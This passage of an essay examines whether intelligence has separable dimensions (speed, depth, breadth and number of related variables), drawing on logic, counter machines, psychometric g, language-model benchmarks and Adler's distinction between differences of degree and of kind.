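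If thirty parts group neatly, though, the limit matters little. A person who can handle four things at a time can arrange the thirty into eight groups, those into two larger groups, and those into one. This works when each group affects the rest only through some simple summary, as with the switches, where you only need to remember whether the count so far is "odd" or "even". Not everything has such a summary. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that almost every possible rule linking many switches to a lamp takes an enormous number of steps to work out if each step combines only two inputs. A typical rule for thirty switches takes tens of millions. So there are a vast number of relations between thirty factors that no human could break into manageable pieces. We don't know whether many of them matter, because the relations we know to be useful come only from those people were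 able to find.

The best support for Raemon comes from the puzzle about the days of the week, where the steps are easy but finding them is hard. If planning how to divide a problem requires grasping the whole of it, a problem too big for anyone to grasp might never be divided. But people also find good ways to divide a problem by trying things until one works, or by borrowing a method from a similar problem. And natural selection, which has no mind, produced the eye, whose many parts depend on one another. So something with many interacting parts doesn't always have to come from a mind that holds them all at once. Ideas that are useless until complete might still require such a mind, since partial versions of them give a searcher nothing to build on.

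A reply to the post suggests instead that invention is slow because people haven't made enough connections in long-term memory, even when the idea itself has only three or four parts. For example, the definition of a prime number is easy to understand, but only somebody who has also learned that multiplying two large primes is easy, and that recovering them from the product is very hard, might think of using them for a digital signature. If Raemon's hypothesis is right rather than the reply's, people with large working memories should have more new ideas, and extra study can't fully make up the difference for everyone else. The post doesn't offer an experiment to decide between the two explanations.

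### Two names for a thousand things

Logic has an exact version of the question of how many things one must keep track of at once. In a logical sentence, a variable such as *x* is a temporary name for a thing. The name can be reused for something else, but then it no longer refers to the first thing. The number of different variables therefore limits how many things the sentence can refer to at once.

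Suppose we want to say that there are at least three things, and the only relation available is whether two things are the same. The sentence is

∃*x* ∃*y* ∃*z* (*x* ≠ *y* and *x* ≠ *z* and *y* ≠ *z*),

where ∃ means "there is". It uses three variables and three comparisons. To say that there are at least *k* things in this way takes *k* variables and *k*(*k* − 1)/2 comparisons, because each thing has to differ from every other.

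No sentence with fewer than *k* variables can express this, however long it is. The proof uses a game with two worlds, one containing *k* − 1 things and the other *k*. Each world has *k* − 1 numbered pebbles. The first player places or moves a pebble in either world, and the second player must do the same with the matching pebble in the other world. The second player loses if two pebbles are on the same thing in one world and on different things in the other. But whenever a pebble is placed or moved, the other *k* − 2 pebbles in that world cover at most *k* − 2 things, so even the smaller world has a free thing. The second player can therefore keep going forever, which by a standard theorem means that no sentence with *k* − 1 variables is true of one world and false of the other.

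Now suppose that the things stand in a line, and that *x* < *y* means that *x* comes before *y*. Two variables are enough to say that there are at least three things:

∃*x* ∃*y* (*x* < *y* and ∃*x* (*y* < *x*)).

In words, there is a thing, another after it, and another after that. The second ∃*x* can reuse the name *x* because the rest of the sentence doesn't refer to the first thing. Anything after *y* in the line must differ from everything before *y*, so the sentence doesn't have to state that they are different. Alternating between the two names is enough to express that there are at least a thousand things, or a million. Expressing that there are at least *k* things takes a chain of *k* steps, because the sentence goes along the line one thing at a time.

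With a third variable, a sentence can establish that there are at least 1,023 things in a chain of ten steps, instead of the 1,023 steps needed when moving along the line. It states that some thing has at least 511 others on each side, that each of those stretches contains a thing with at least 255 others on each side within the stretch, and so on. Two of the variables mark the ends of a stretch, and the third marks its middle.

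So depth can replace variable count here, but only when the things are in order. Without the order, two variables aren't enough to express that there are three things. A shepherd who counts sheep as they wander around a field has to remember which ones he has counted. If he drives them through a gate one by one, he only has to remember the number so far. The number of variables a reasoner needs depends on the structure of the subject, and sometimes the reasoner can add that structure.

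### When more factors don't help

A mind that can take more factors into account won't necessarily judge better by doing so. In 1973 the psychologist Paul Slovic reported on a study of eight experienced handicappers, people who predict the results of horse races. They chose the facts about past performance they most wanted, then used 5, 10, 20 and finally 40 of those facts to predict the results of real races with the names removed. On average, their predictions were no more accurate with 40 facts than with 5, but their confidence rose steadily.

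The sample was only eight handicappers, and they first picked the five items they thought most useful, so the later items may have added little. The result is still informative, because the handicappers became more confident, as though the extra items were helping.

Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, tested *Take The Best*, a method that bases each decision on a single reason. The task was to say which of two German cities has more people, using cues such as whether a city has a university or a team in the top football league. The method checks the most reliable cue first. If only one city has a football team, for example, it chooses that city and ignores the remaining cues. If the cue doesn't separate the cities, it goes on to the next. In a computer simulation, the method used about three of the ten available cues on average and was about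 as accurate as multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs them all.

One cue can do so well because the cues overlap, and because each points the same way whatever the others are. Large cities tend to have universities, football teams and good railway connections, and a football team is still a sign of a large city when there is also a university. The results for the handicappers and the German cities are therefore evidence of how many factors people consult, but very little evidence of how many they relate. Take The Best would do no better than a coin toss on the lamp with five switches, because the position of any single switch doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on.

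### Language models and related variables

Recent tests of language models have varied all three quantities, sometimes under the same name. *RELIC* (2025) gave models the rules of an invented grammar and asked whether a string of symbols obeyed them. Accuracy fell as the number of rules grew, and with nearly 500 rules every model scored at or below chance. This mostly tests how many facts a model can hold and search, since no single step in applying a grammar relates 500 rules.

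In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026), five models had to work out whom a description referred to in a network of personal relations. Their average accuracy fell from 93.0 per cent at the lowest level of complexity to 82.4 per cent at the highest. GPT-4.1 lost about five points and Llama 3.3 lost almost twenty. A phrase such as "Ann's friend's parent" can be resolved one relation at a time, so such tasks mainly measure depth.

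*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) comes closest to testing variable count, and uses Halford's definition of it. In one set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 were given a grid of numbers with one missing and chose the missing number from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. When each number was the previous one plus a fixed amount, the models were still about 91 per cent accurate on grids of 30 rows by 30 columns. When each row contained the same numbers in a different order, so that the answer depended on a whole row, Claude and Gemini did no better than chance on grids of that size, and GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped by nearly 40 per cent. When the last number in a row was the sum of the others, or the negative of that sum, only GPT-5.2 beat chance on a nine by nine grid, with 21 per cent accuracy. Having more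 to read can't explain the difference, because the easy and hard grids could be the same size.

It is less clear that the models failed because they couldn't relate enough variables. A model can add a row of thirty numbers by keeping a running total, and can find a missing number by crossing off the others one at a time. *REL* assigns a complexity of only two to a task with up to fifty molecules, because a model can compare them one after another. The row tasks don't have a high complexity either, by the same reasoning and by Halford's rule of using the least demanding method. But the models first had to find the rule, which may be the hard part, as planning is in the puzzle about the days.

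In the benchmark's biology task, models had to name exactly which species in a family tree had independently acquired the same stretch of a sequence. Average accuracy fell from 35 per cent with four such species to 1 per cent with twenty-five. *REL* counts each species as another variable to relate, but a longer list also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model identified each species separately and got all four right 35 per cent of the time. Its success rate per species would be about 77 per cent, and it would get all twenty-five right only about 0.1 per cent of the time. The observed fall was less steep than this, so explaining it doesn't require a limit on how many species a model can relate at once.

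The researchers also raised the limit on the models' output from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens so that they could reason for longer. Accuracy rose by 2 to 3 per cent on two of the number tasks and by 0.4 per cent on average in chemistry, which the researchers took as a sign that the problem wasn't a lack of steps. But 16,384 tokens is a low limit for a reasoning model, and other researchers have allowed eight times as many. *REL* also acknowledges that limits on length made some answers invalid. All three models date from late 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

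*Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (2026) examined the internal activity of models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters as they processed artificial prompts about relations between three, four, five or six things. The researchers looked for a mathematical trace of the number of things in each relation, and in all three models it was strongest at the correct number. The trace was still present when they used half of the prompts to choose which layer to examine and tested that layer on the other half. A relation of six things is beyond Halford's limit for humans, but a trace of it in a model's internal activity doesn't show that the model can use all six in one step of reasoning.

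## Whether the four can be told apart

Two variables are enough to say that there are a thousand things arranged in a line, but not that there are three things scattered in a field. So extra steps can make up for a shortage of variables in some cases but not others. For every pair of the four dimensions, we can ask whether more of one makes up for less of the other. If a reasoner could always replace one with a modest amount of another, in both directions, there would be little reason to treat them as separate.

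### A computer with two numbers

In 1961 Marvin Minsky proved that a machine with only two variables can compute anything that any computer can. Each variable is a counter that holds a whole number of any size. The machine follows a fixed program and can only add one to a counter, subtract one, or check whether a counter is zero.

*Minsky Did Theory* (2009), a blog post by the computer scientist Richard Lipton, explains the main trick. It was already easy to show that a machine with enough counters can imitate any computer, and four are enough. Minsky packed the four numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* into a single number, 2^*a* × 3^*b* × 5^*c* × 7^*d*. For example, 3, 2, 1 and 0 become 8 × 9 × 5 = 360, and no other four numbers give 360. To add one to *c*, the machine multiplies the packed number by five, repeatedly taking one from the first counter and adding five to the second until the first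 is empty. To check whether *c* is zero, it moves the number to the other counter one unit at a time and keeps track of the remainder after division by five.

This takes a very large number of steps. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are all ten, the packed number is about 1.7 × 10²³. Adding one to any of them means counting through the whole packed number, which would take over five million years at a billion units a second. A machine with four counters does it in one step. The packed number also needs 78 binary digits of memory, compared with 16 for four separate tens.

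A two-counter machine also can't pack the numbers itself. *HAKMEM* (Beeler, Gosper and Schroeppel, 1972), a collection of mathematical and programming notes from MIT, records a proof that such a machine cannot produce 2^*N* when given *N*. It can therefore compute everything computable only if its input arrives in a special code.

A third or fourth counter makes a great difference to speed. Schroeppel described a four-counter machine that multiplies two numbers fairly quickly, but his method for three counters relied on an exponential code. Petersen's *Efficient Computation by Three Counter Machines* (2015) showed that three counters can multiply in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the numbers. More generally, *Real time counter machines* proves that *m* + 1 counters can generate some sequences faster than *m* can.

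A counter machine never relates two counters in one step, because each instruction involves only one of them. Minsky's result is therefore about how many quantities a reasoner has to hold, rather than how many it can relate. But it shows that limiting the number of chunks in working memory does little to limit what a person can store unless the size of each chunk is also limited. A person with a single chunk of unlimited size could store anything in it, although retrieving it might take millions of years.

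### Working it out again

Someone who multiplies 47 by 36 in her head and forgets that thirty 47s are 1,410 can work it out again, using more steps but less memory than if she had kept it in mind. Computer scientists have long asked how much memory a computer can save by recomputing results in this way.

A calculation of *t* steps needs at most about *t* units of memory, since each step can write only a fixed amount. In the 1970s Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant reduced this to about *t*/log *t*, and nobody found a better general method for fifty years. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) then proved that about √(*t* log *t*) is enough. Ignoring constant factors, a calculation of a trillion steps needs about 25 billion units of memory by the old method and 6 million by the new one.

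Williams divides the calculation into blocks of *b* steps. The last block needs results from a few earlier blocks, each of those needs results from blocks earlier still, and so on, which gives a tree about *t*/*b* levels high. The computer doesn't store these results, but works them out again whenever it needs them. Done in the obvious way, this saves nothing, because the computer has to keep an intermediate result of size *b* at every level, and *b* × *t*/*b* is *t*. In 2024, however, James Cook and Ian Mertz published a way to evaluate such trees that uses the same memory again at each level. The total is then about

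*b* + (*t*/*b*) log *b*.

Larger blocks increase the first term and smaller blocks increase the second. The total is smallest when *b* is about √(*t* log *t*).

Saving this memory takes much more time, because Cook and Mertz's method needs a number of steps exponential in *b* to process one block. For a calculation of only a million steps, *b* is about 4,500, and 2⁴⁵⁰⁰ has more than 1,300 digits. Williams leaves open whether a computer could save a useful amount of memory with a smaller increase in time. The theorem covers the multitape Turing machine, a standard theoretical model of a computer. Nobody knows how to extend it to every machine that can jump to any place in its memory, as real computers do.

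The theorem also implies that time and memory are different resources. Some problems need only *n* units of memory but take nearly *n*² steps on a multitape machine, whatever the method.

### The table of exchanges

In the table below, *W* is the total number of operations in a method, *D* is its longest chain of dependent steps, and *p* is the number of reasoners sharing the work.

| What is short | What replaces it | Cost | Verdict |
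|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Speed | Trying *k* alternatives in turn takes *k* times as many steps, plus memory for unfinished work | Cheap |
| Breadth | Depth | Checking each step before the next can replace billions of complete attempts with a hundred guesses | Cheap, if each step can be checked |
| Depth | Speed | Thinking *k* times as fast allows a chain *k* times as long before a deadline | Cheap, unless errors are what limit the chain |
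| Speed | Breadth | *p* reasoners take at most *W*/*p* + *D* | Cheap for separate parts, useless within a chain |
| Depth | Breadth | A table of answers for *n* yes-or-no facts has 2^*n* entries | Ruinous, and for some problems probably no affordable method exists |
| Depth or speed | Variable count | Each extra yes-or-no factor doubles the number of cases that one step covers | Cheap for a few factors, ruinous for many |
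| Variable count | Depth, where the factors have a simple summary | About one step for each factor | Cheap |
| Variable count | Depth, where they have none | Tens of millions of steps for a typical rule with thirty switches | Ruinous |
| Variable count | Breadth | Reasoners who each see some of the factors have to combine what they saw | No help without more depth |
| Variable count | Speed | Extra time helps only if it goes on extra steps | No help without more depth |
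| Number of counters | Larger numbers and more steps | Millions of years for one addition | Ruinous |
| Memory | Time | √(*t* log *t*) memory, with exponential time for each block | Ruinous by the only known method |

Most of the efficient exchanges among the four dimensions work in only one direction. If the four were a single resource, a reasoner could exchange one for another and back again without losing much. A fast mind can do the work of many slow ones, but many slow minds can't finish a single chain of steps as quickly as a fast one. Most computer scientists believe that no practical number of processors could replace the long chains that P-complete problems seem to require. Longer sentences provably can't always make up for having fewer variables, because with too few variables, no sentence of any length can express how many things there are in an unordered collection.

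Many everyday problems nevertheless fall in the less demanding rows. They split into separate parts, their factors have simple summaries, and there is time to try one approach after another. Someone who watched a mind solve only such problems would find it hard to tell which of the four it had most of.

### What correlated test scores mean

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Charles Spearman reported this in 1904 and proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explained it. Statisticians estimate *g* as the weighted total of test scores that captures the most variation between people. That total typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Estimates of *g* from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and *g* predicts school results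 and performance at work.

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, the standard classification of human abilities, separates speed from working memory. It puts *g* at the top, about ten broad abilities below it and many narrow ones below those. The broad abilities include reasoning with new material, acquired knowledge, processing speed and working memory. Speed has its own factor because speed tests correlate with each other more than *g* alone would predict, and the same is true of memory tests. Depth and variable count have no factors of their own, and both probably contribute to reasoning. The closest factor to breadth is fluency, which psychologists test by asking, for example, how many uses for a brick someone can think of in a minute.

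Some psychologists have suspected that two of these factors are the same. In 1990 Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal gave reasoning and working-memory tests to four groups totaling more than 2,000 people. They estimated correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 between the two underlying abilities, and asked in their title whether reasoning was "little more than" working-memory capacity. Later estimates were lower. Ackerman, Beier and Boyle (2005) combined many studies and put the correlation between working memory and general intelligence at about 0.48. Kane, Hambrick and Conway replied the same year with a reanalysis of 14 data sets that gave 0.72 for working memory and reasoning, which means the two share about half of their variation. Even in the 1990 results, working memory correlated more strongly with speed, and reasoning with general knowledge.

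But even a correlation of 1 would not show that two abilities are the same. Computers sold between 1980 and 2000 had steadily faster processors and more memory, so the two correlate very strongly across all of them. Yet an owner could add memory without changing the processor, because they are separate parts. They correlate because both improved with the year of manufacture. In people, health, schooling or genes could similarly raise several separate abilities together.

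A general factor can appear even when there is no general ability. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson suggested that each test draws on a sample from a very large pool of small, unrelated abilities. Suppose there are a thousand of these and each test uses a random half. Any two tests will share about 250 of the 500 abilities each uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. With ten such tests, the first weighted total accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 55 per cent, of the variation. That is well within the range for human *g*, although nothing in the model corresponds to general intelligence. Krakauer lists other similar explanations, including *mutualism*, in which separate abilities help each other grow during childhood.

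Two abilities can also rise together across people even though raising one lowers the other within a person. Good typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners, but any one of them will make more mistakes if she types faster. To find out what more speed or more depth does to a reasoner, researchers have to change that one property and hold the others constant.

### An experiment to separate them

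Suppose a computer shows people lamp puzzles, each with four starting patterns and eight stages. At each stage, a printed rule determines whether a new lamp comes on, based on the states of other lamps. The player must find the starting pattern that leaves both the fourth and the eighth new lamps on. In each comparison below, the experimenter makes one of the four demands harder and leaves the other three at their easier setting.

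| Demand | Easier version | Harder version | Held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Each stage stays on screen for six seconds | Three seconds | The puzzle itself |
| Depth | Two separate chains of four stages | One chain of eight stages | The number of stages and of results |
| Breadth | The player finishes one pattern before starting the next | All four patterns advance together, one stage at a time | The same 32 stages |
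| Variable count | Two rules, each relating two lamps to a new one | One rule relating four lamps to a new one | The number of lamps shown and the amount to read |

The last comparison follows the controls Halford's group used in its graph experiment. The four-lamp rules would have to be arbitrary, with no simple summary, because otherwise players could consider the lamps one at a time.

For each player, the experimenter records how much accuracy falls in each comparison. She then provides help, such as unlimited time or paper for writing down the state of each lamp, and sees which losses shrink.

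If players can handle four-lamp rules when given unlimited time, they were splitting the rules into steps, and the apparent limit on variables was a limit on how many steps they could complete in the time allowed. If neither extra time nor paper helps with four-lamp rules, but both help with long chains, the number of variables is a separate limit. If paper reduces the losses from depth, breadth and variable count by about the same amount, all three probably depend on the same store of memory. If a player's losses all shrink together whichever help is given, that would be evidence that there is only one resource.

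The losses might also be correlated across people, so that those who struggle with long chains also struggle with four-lamp rules, even though each kind of help removes only one loss. That would mean the abilities are separate but have a common cause, as an old computer tends to have both little memory and a slow processor because of its age. The correlations behind *g* are compatible with both this explanation and a single resource, so we can't decide between them from test scores alone.

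Language models are easier to experiment on in some ways, because researchers can directly set how long a model's attempts are and how many it makes. Running the same model on faster chips changes only its speed. Researchers can't directly set how many factors a model relates in one step, so they can only vary the task.

### One factor in the benchmarks

Several researchers have applied the same statistics to language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark (a standard set of test questions) as a mental test. One factor usually accounts for most of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and put that factor's share at 75 per cent. Krakauer found a share of 90 per cent in 19 models with scores on all five of his main benchmarks.

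Part of the reason is that newer models are better at everything, as newer computers were. Krakauer tested for this by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date. The main factor then accounted for 77 per cent, so release date explains some of it but not most.

Some analyses find more than one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an early study of 29 models that found three correlated factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. It also describes a later study in which a general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation and a second factor covered knowledge, reading and writing. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), a set of creativity tests given to 83 models, one factor accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variation, and for 76.8 per cent after the researchers statistically removed the effect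 of reasoning ability. Creativity in models may therefore be partly separate from reasoning, even though each looks like a single factor when tested on its own.

Krakauer also reports a possible split that resembles the distinction between depth and breadth. Among models released from September 2024 onward, when companies began training them to reason at length before answering, a second factor seemed to separate "depth of search" (hard mathematics and science) from "breadth of recall" (general knowledge, simple arithmetic and short programs). But there were only four such models, which can differ in at most three independent ways, so a sizeable second factor would often appear by chance. Krakauer says the split can't be confirmed. Besides, "breadth of recall" describes the range of a model's knowledge rather than the number of alternatives it considers.

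After subtracting the main factor, he finds that most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative, averaging −0.24, and he takes this as further evidence of specialised abilities underneath the general one. Arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same average. When five benchmarks contribute about equally to a factor, as these do, each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero, which forces the average correlation to about −1/4. The individual correlations are more informative than the average. Hard mathematics still correlated with hard science (0.59), and simple arithmetic with programming (0.53). But the correlation between hard mathematics and hard science fell from 0.92 in one group of models to 0.13 in the next, and both groups were small.

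None of these benchmarks varies speed, depth, breadth or variable count separately. A hard mathematics problem may need a long chain of reasoning, several approaches and a difficult judgement about many variables together, so a factor analysis of such scores cannot separate these demands.

### Separate marks for speed and memory

In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) defined artificial general intelligence as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as varied and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model to divide these abilities into ten categories worth ten points each, with separate marks for speed, working memory, and the storage and retrieval of long-term memories.

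Between GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), the mark for on-the-spot reasoning rose from 0 to 7 and the mark for working memory rose from 2 to about 4, while speed stayed at 3 and long-term storage stayed at 0. This uneven change is better evidence of separate abilities than a factor analysis of similar benchmarks, although two models from one company are a very small sample.

The speed score still doesn't measure only steps per second, because it depends on how long a model takes to finish simple tasks. A model that writes a page of reasoning before it answers will be slow even if it produces each word as quickly as a model that answers immediately. Timing a person on a test has the same problem, because the total time doesn't show whether they think slowly or think about more.

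### What a time horizon mixes together

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can do. Researchers record how long skilled people take over each task, then fit a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to that time. The *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. An AI with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The hour is the person's working time, not the AI's, so the AI's own speed hardly affects the measure.

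Greater reliability alone can lengthen an AI's horizon, so a longer horizon doesn't necessarily show greater depth. If an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of a task, its horizon lengthens as its error rate falls, just as the longest reliable chain of steps does. The task length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time is then ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or about 32 per cent, of its 50 per cent horizon. An AI with a 50 per cent horizon of eight hours would manage about two and a half hours at 80 per cent and seven minutes at 99 per cent.

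METR's original study (2025) found that the 80 per cent horizon was only about a fifth of the 50 per cent one. Success therefore falls more gradually with task length than it would if the risk of failure per minute were fixed. We would expect this if tasks of the same length also differ in other ways, so that some long ones are easy for an AI and some short ones are impossible.

Knowledge is one of those ways. When METR compared people fixing the same problems in its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, because the contractors had to find out things the staff already knew. If an AI has absorbed that kind of knowledge in training, a task that takes a person eight hours may require only a short chain of reasoning. An hour of human work could also be sixty unrelated one-minute jobs, or ten attempts at one idea, rather than a single chain.

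The time horizon may still be a good guide to what an AI can do for an employer, because employers care whether the work gets done. But two systems with the same horizon could have reached it in quite different ways, so it reveals little about how either one reasons.

### Kelly's case against a single scale

If abilities can vary separately, it may make no sense to ask whether one mind is smarter than another. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argues this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium). Every living species has been evolving for equally long, and biologists now draw them around the rim of a circle instead of on a ladder with fish below mammals and mammals below humans. Kelly thinks minds don't form a ladder either. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus in order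 of intelligence, because each is good at different things.

Kelly lists more than twenty kinds of possible mind, including one like ours but faster, a slow one with vast memory, and one made of millions of dim minds working together. He expects each to be weaker in some ways because it is stronger in others, since engineers can't optimise everything at once. Machines already outdo us at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. He therefore calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He answers the objection that all computers are equivalent by saying this is true only with unlimited time and memory. The two-counter machine supports his answer, since it is equivalent to any computer in that sense but would be useless for almost everything.

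People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and in language models a common factor explains even more of the variation in scores. If being good at one thing usually meant being bad at another, the scores would correlate negatively. Kelly expected many narrow systems with different strengths, but he was writing before language models became widely used. A single model now translates, writes programs and solves competition mathematics.

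This is good evidence against trade-offs within a group of similar minds, but much weaker evidence about minds in general. People share the same basic brain structure, and most language models share a design and much of their training text. The common factor would probably shrink if the sample included squirrels and calculators, and human *g* can't be used to rate an octopus's intelligence.

Another way to get a single scale is to define one. Sotala uses a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who reviewed about 70 definitions of intelligence and settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formal version, an agent's intelligence is the reward it can earn across all possible environments, each with a fixed weight, which places every mind on one scale. But somebody has to choose the weights, and a different choice could reverse the order of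 two minds with different strengths.

Kelly is right that intelligence has several dimensions, but his conclusion doesn't follow. A mind that thought faster than any person, followed longer chains, considered more alternatives, related more factors and was worse at nothing would be smarter than us however we weighted those abilities. In the same way, people can agree that one house is better than another if it is larger, warmer, cheaper and better placed, even if they disagree about how much each of these matters. The weights matter only when each mind is ahead in something. An enormously fast mind that could relate only two factors at a time would easily beat us at some problems and fail at others that we find simple, and we couldn't predict which from a single number.

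## When a difference of degree becomes a difference of kind

A mind that reasoned faster, more deeply, more broadly and with more variables than we do would be smarter than us, but it might only have more of the abilities we already have. Bostrom's quality superintelligence is supposed to differ from us as we differ from animals. Philosophers were arguing about what sort of difference separates humans from animals long before anyone applied the comparison to machines. The American philosopher Mortimer Adler set out the possible answers in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967).

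### Adler's distinctions

Two things differ *in degree* if they share some property and one has more of it. Adler's example, from his later book *Intellect*, is two runways, one longer than the other. Two things differ *in kind* if one has a property that the other lacks, as a triangle has angles and a circle has none. One such property is enough. Finding more makes us surer that the difference is one of kind, but doesn't make it greater.

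Adler then divided differences in kind by their causes. A *superficial* difference in kind comes from an underlying difference of degree, when one thing is above some critical threshold and the other is below it. We can walk on ice and swim in water, but both consist of the same molecules, which move differently at different temperatures. No such threshold explains a *radical* difference in kind. "Superficial" is a little misleading, because it describes the cause of a difference and not its importance. The difference between ice and steam is superficial in Adler's sense, but only steam can drive a locomotive.

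Some differences in kind are only apparent. In *Identity and "The Difference"* (1968), a discussion of Adler's book, Judith Economos of the RAND Corporation explains that two things may seem to differ in kind because the gap between them is large and we have no examples in between. If intermediate cases are possible, the difference is one of degree.

Adler found it hard to give an example of a radical difference. He expected that someone would always find an underlying difference of degree in physics, and in biology below the human level. But he thought that humans differ radically from other animals. He argued that only humans use language to state things, so only humans have concepts, such as the general idea of a triangle. He concluded that concepts aren't physical, because they are general and every physical thing is particular, and that the power to think with them isn't physical either.

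Economos rejected this argument. The word "triangle" is general, but each utterance of it is a particular event, and a thought about triangles could likewise be a particular event in a brain. She also pointed out that Adler's definition is weaker than it looks, since by his standard a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. Some differences in kind may depend on how we describe things. A gas has a temperature and a single molecule doesn't, but only because the concept of temperature doesn't apply to single molecules.

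In an August 1967 lecture, also called *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* and reprinted in 2007, Adler said that Alan Turing's game could prove him wrong. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Adler held that if the interrogator could do no better than guess, that would show that matter can think and that humans differ from animals only superficially. Repeated failures by machines would only make a radical difference more probable. He expected an answer within fifty to a hundred and fifty years. Language models can now converse about almost anything, which on Adler's terms is strong evidence against a radical difference, even if a patient expert can still sometimes tell a model from a person.

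People who debate superintelligence usually mean one of three things by a "qualitative" difference. Some mean a very large gap, which may be only an apparent difference in kind. Others mean that a mind with enough of some ordinary capacity can do things that a mind with slightly less can't do at all, which is Adler's superficial difference. Still others mean that the better mind has a component or method that the lesser one lacks, as in Bostrom's better architectures or Shanahan's requirement of something more than size, speed and numbers. They rarely mean a radical difference in Adler's sense, since hardly any of them think a machine would need something immaterial. But Adler's scheme has no clear place for a new part that is entirely physical. He believed that the human brain had a speech area found in no other animal, but he wasn't prepared to say whether that would make the difference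 radical.

### Three tests

If we can observe only what two minds do, we can still test how they differ in three ways. We can ask whether the lesser mind could reach the other's result with more time and paper, and whether it could understand that result after seeing it. We can also ask whether steadily improving the lesser mind would at some point produce a sudden jump in what it could do.

Many apparent differences in ability disappear when people have time and paper. Very few people can multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their heads, but most could do it on paper. Even someone who gets one operation in twenty wrong can do each operation five times and take the most common result, which cuts the error rate to about one in 860 if the mistakes are independent.

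The test becomes too easy, though, if someone else supplies the method. A patient clerk with unlimited paper could work through any computer program by hand and get the same answers as the computer, and some people argue from this that human minds are universal. But the clerk may not understand what she is calculating, and she might never have found the program herself. A monkey couldn't use even the fastest computer imaginable to get more bananas. The test is more informative if the lesser mind must find the method as well as carry it out. A dog would presumably fail this version however fast its mind ran, and nobody knows how far people would get.

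Understanding a result is usually easier than finding it. Anyone given the prime factors of a huge number can check them by multiplying. For some other results, it is harder to say whether a person can understand them. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map by using a computer to check nearly two thousand cases. A mathematician can see why those cases are sufficient and can follow any one of them, but can't hold them all in mind at once.

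Chess is an even harder case. Databases of every position with seven or fewer pieces contain forced wins more than 500 moves long. A grandmaster can confirm from the database that each move is best and still see no plan that explains why the moves win, and there may be no explanation much shorter than the list of moves. The result of this test also depends on how much teaching we allow. Most four-year-olds can't follow algebra but many can ten years later, whereas nobody has managed to teach it to a chimpanzee.

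A participant in the discussion below Grace's guide to Bostrom's chapter proposed the test for sudden jumps. As a system gets steadily faster, the time it needs for any given task falls steadily, but as its quality improves steadily, the time for some tasks can fall all at once. The participant's example was the problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Checking every way to split 60 points takes about eighteen years at a billion splits a second. A quick method might guarantee a result within 20 per cent of the best, and researchers might gradually improve this guarantee to 15 per cent. Someone who must be sure of coming within 15 per cent has to use the slow method until the quick one reaches that guarantee, at which point the time needed drops from years to moments.

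But speed can also produce a jump if there is a deadline. For example, cutting the time needed to forecast the next day's weather from 25 hours to 23 makes the forecast available in time to use. The test therefore has to measure how long a task takes rather than whether the system meets a deadline. Some improvements in method also produce no jump. A better design for a clinical trial may give a reliable answer with fewer patients, but a larger trial of the old design would have given a reliable answer too.

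A better method can also look like more speed. If one way of sorting *n* items takes *n*² steps and another takes *n* log₂ *n*, the second is about 50,000 times as fast for a million items. The first could match it on a computer that was faster by the same factor, but for a billion items the computer would have to be about 33 million times as fast. No fixed increase in speed is equivalent to the better method at every size, which is a reason to consider the change one of quality even when there is no sudden jump.

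### Humans and other apes

Writers who expect machines to surpass us in kind often compare us with chimpanzees. As far as anyone can tell, a chimpanzee couldn't prove a theorem however much time and paper it had, and couldn't follow the proof if someone explained it. We can't easily check whether this difference arose in a sudden jump, because the species between us and our last common ancestor with chimpanzees are extinct. If *Homo erectus* and the others were still alive, we might see a series of small steps instead of a gap.

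Adler knew that researchers had taught chimpanzees several hundred symbols, but he didn't think this narrowed the gap, because the animals used symbols only for things they had perceived and didn't combine them as parts of speech. A child, by contrast, can learn what a kindergarten is from a description, before she has seen one. Adler also claimed that no older chimpanzee had passed its symbols on to a younger one. That is doubtful, since Roger and Deborah Fouts reported that Loulis, a young chimpanzee whose keepers avoided signing in front of him, learned dozens of signs from other chimpanzees.

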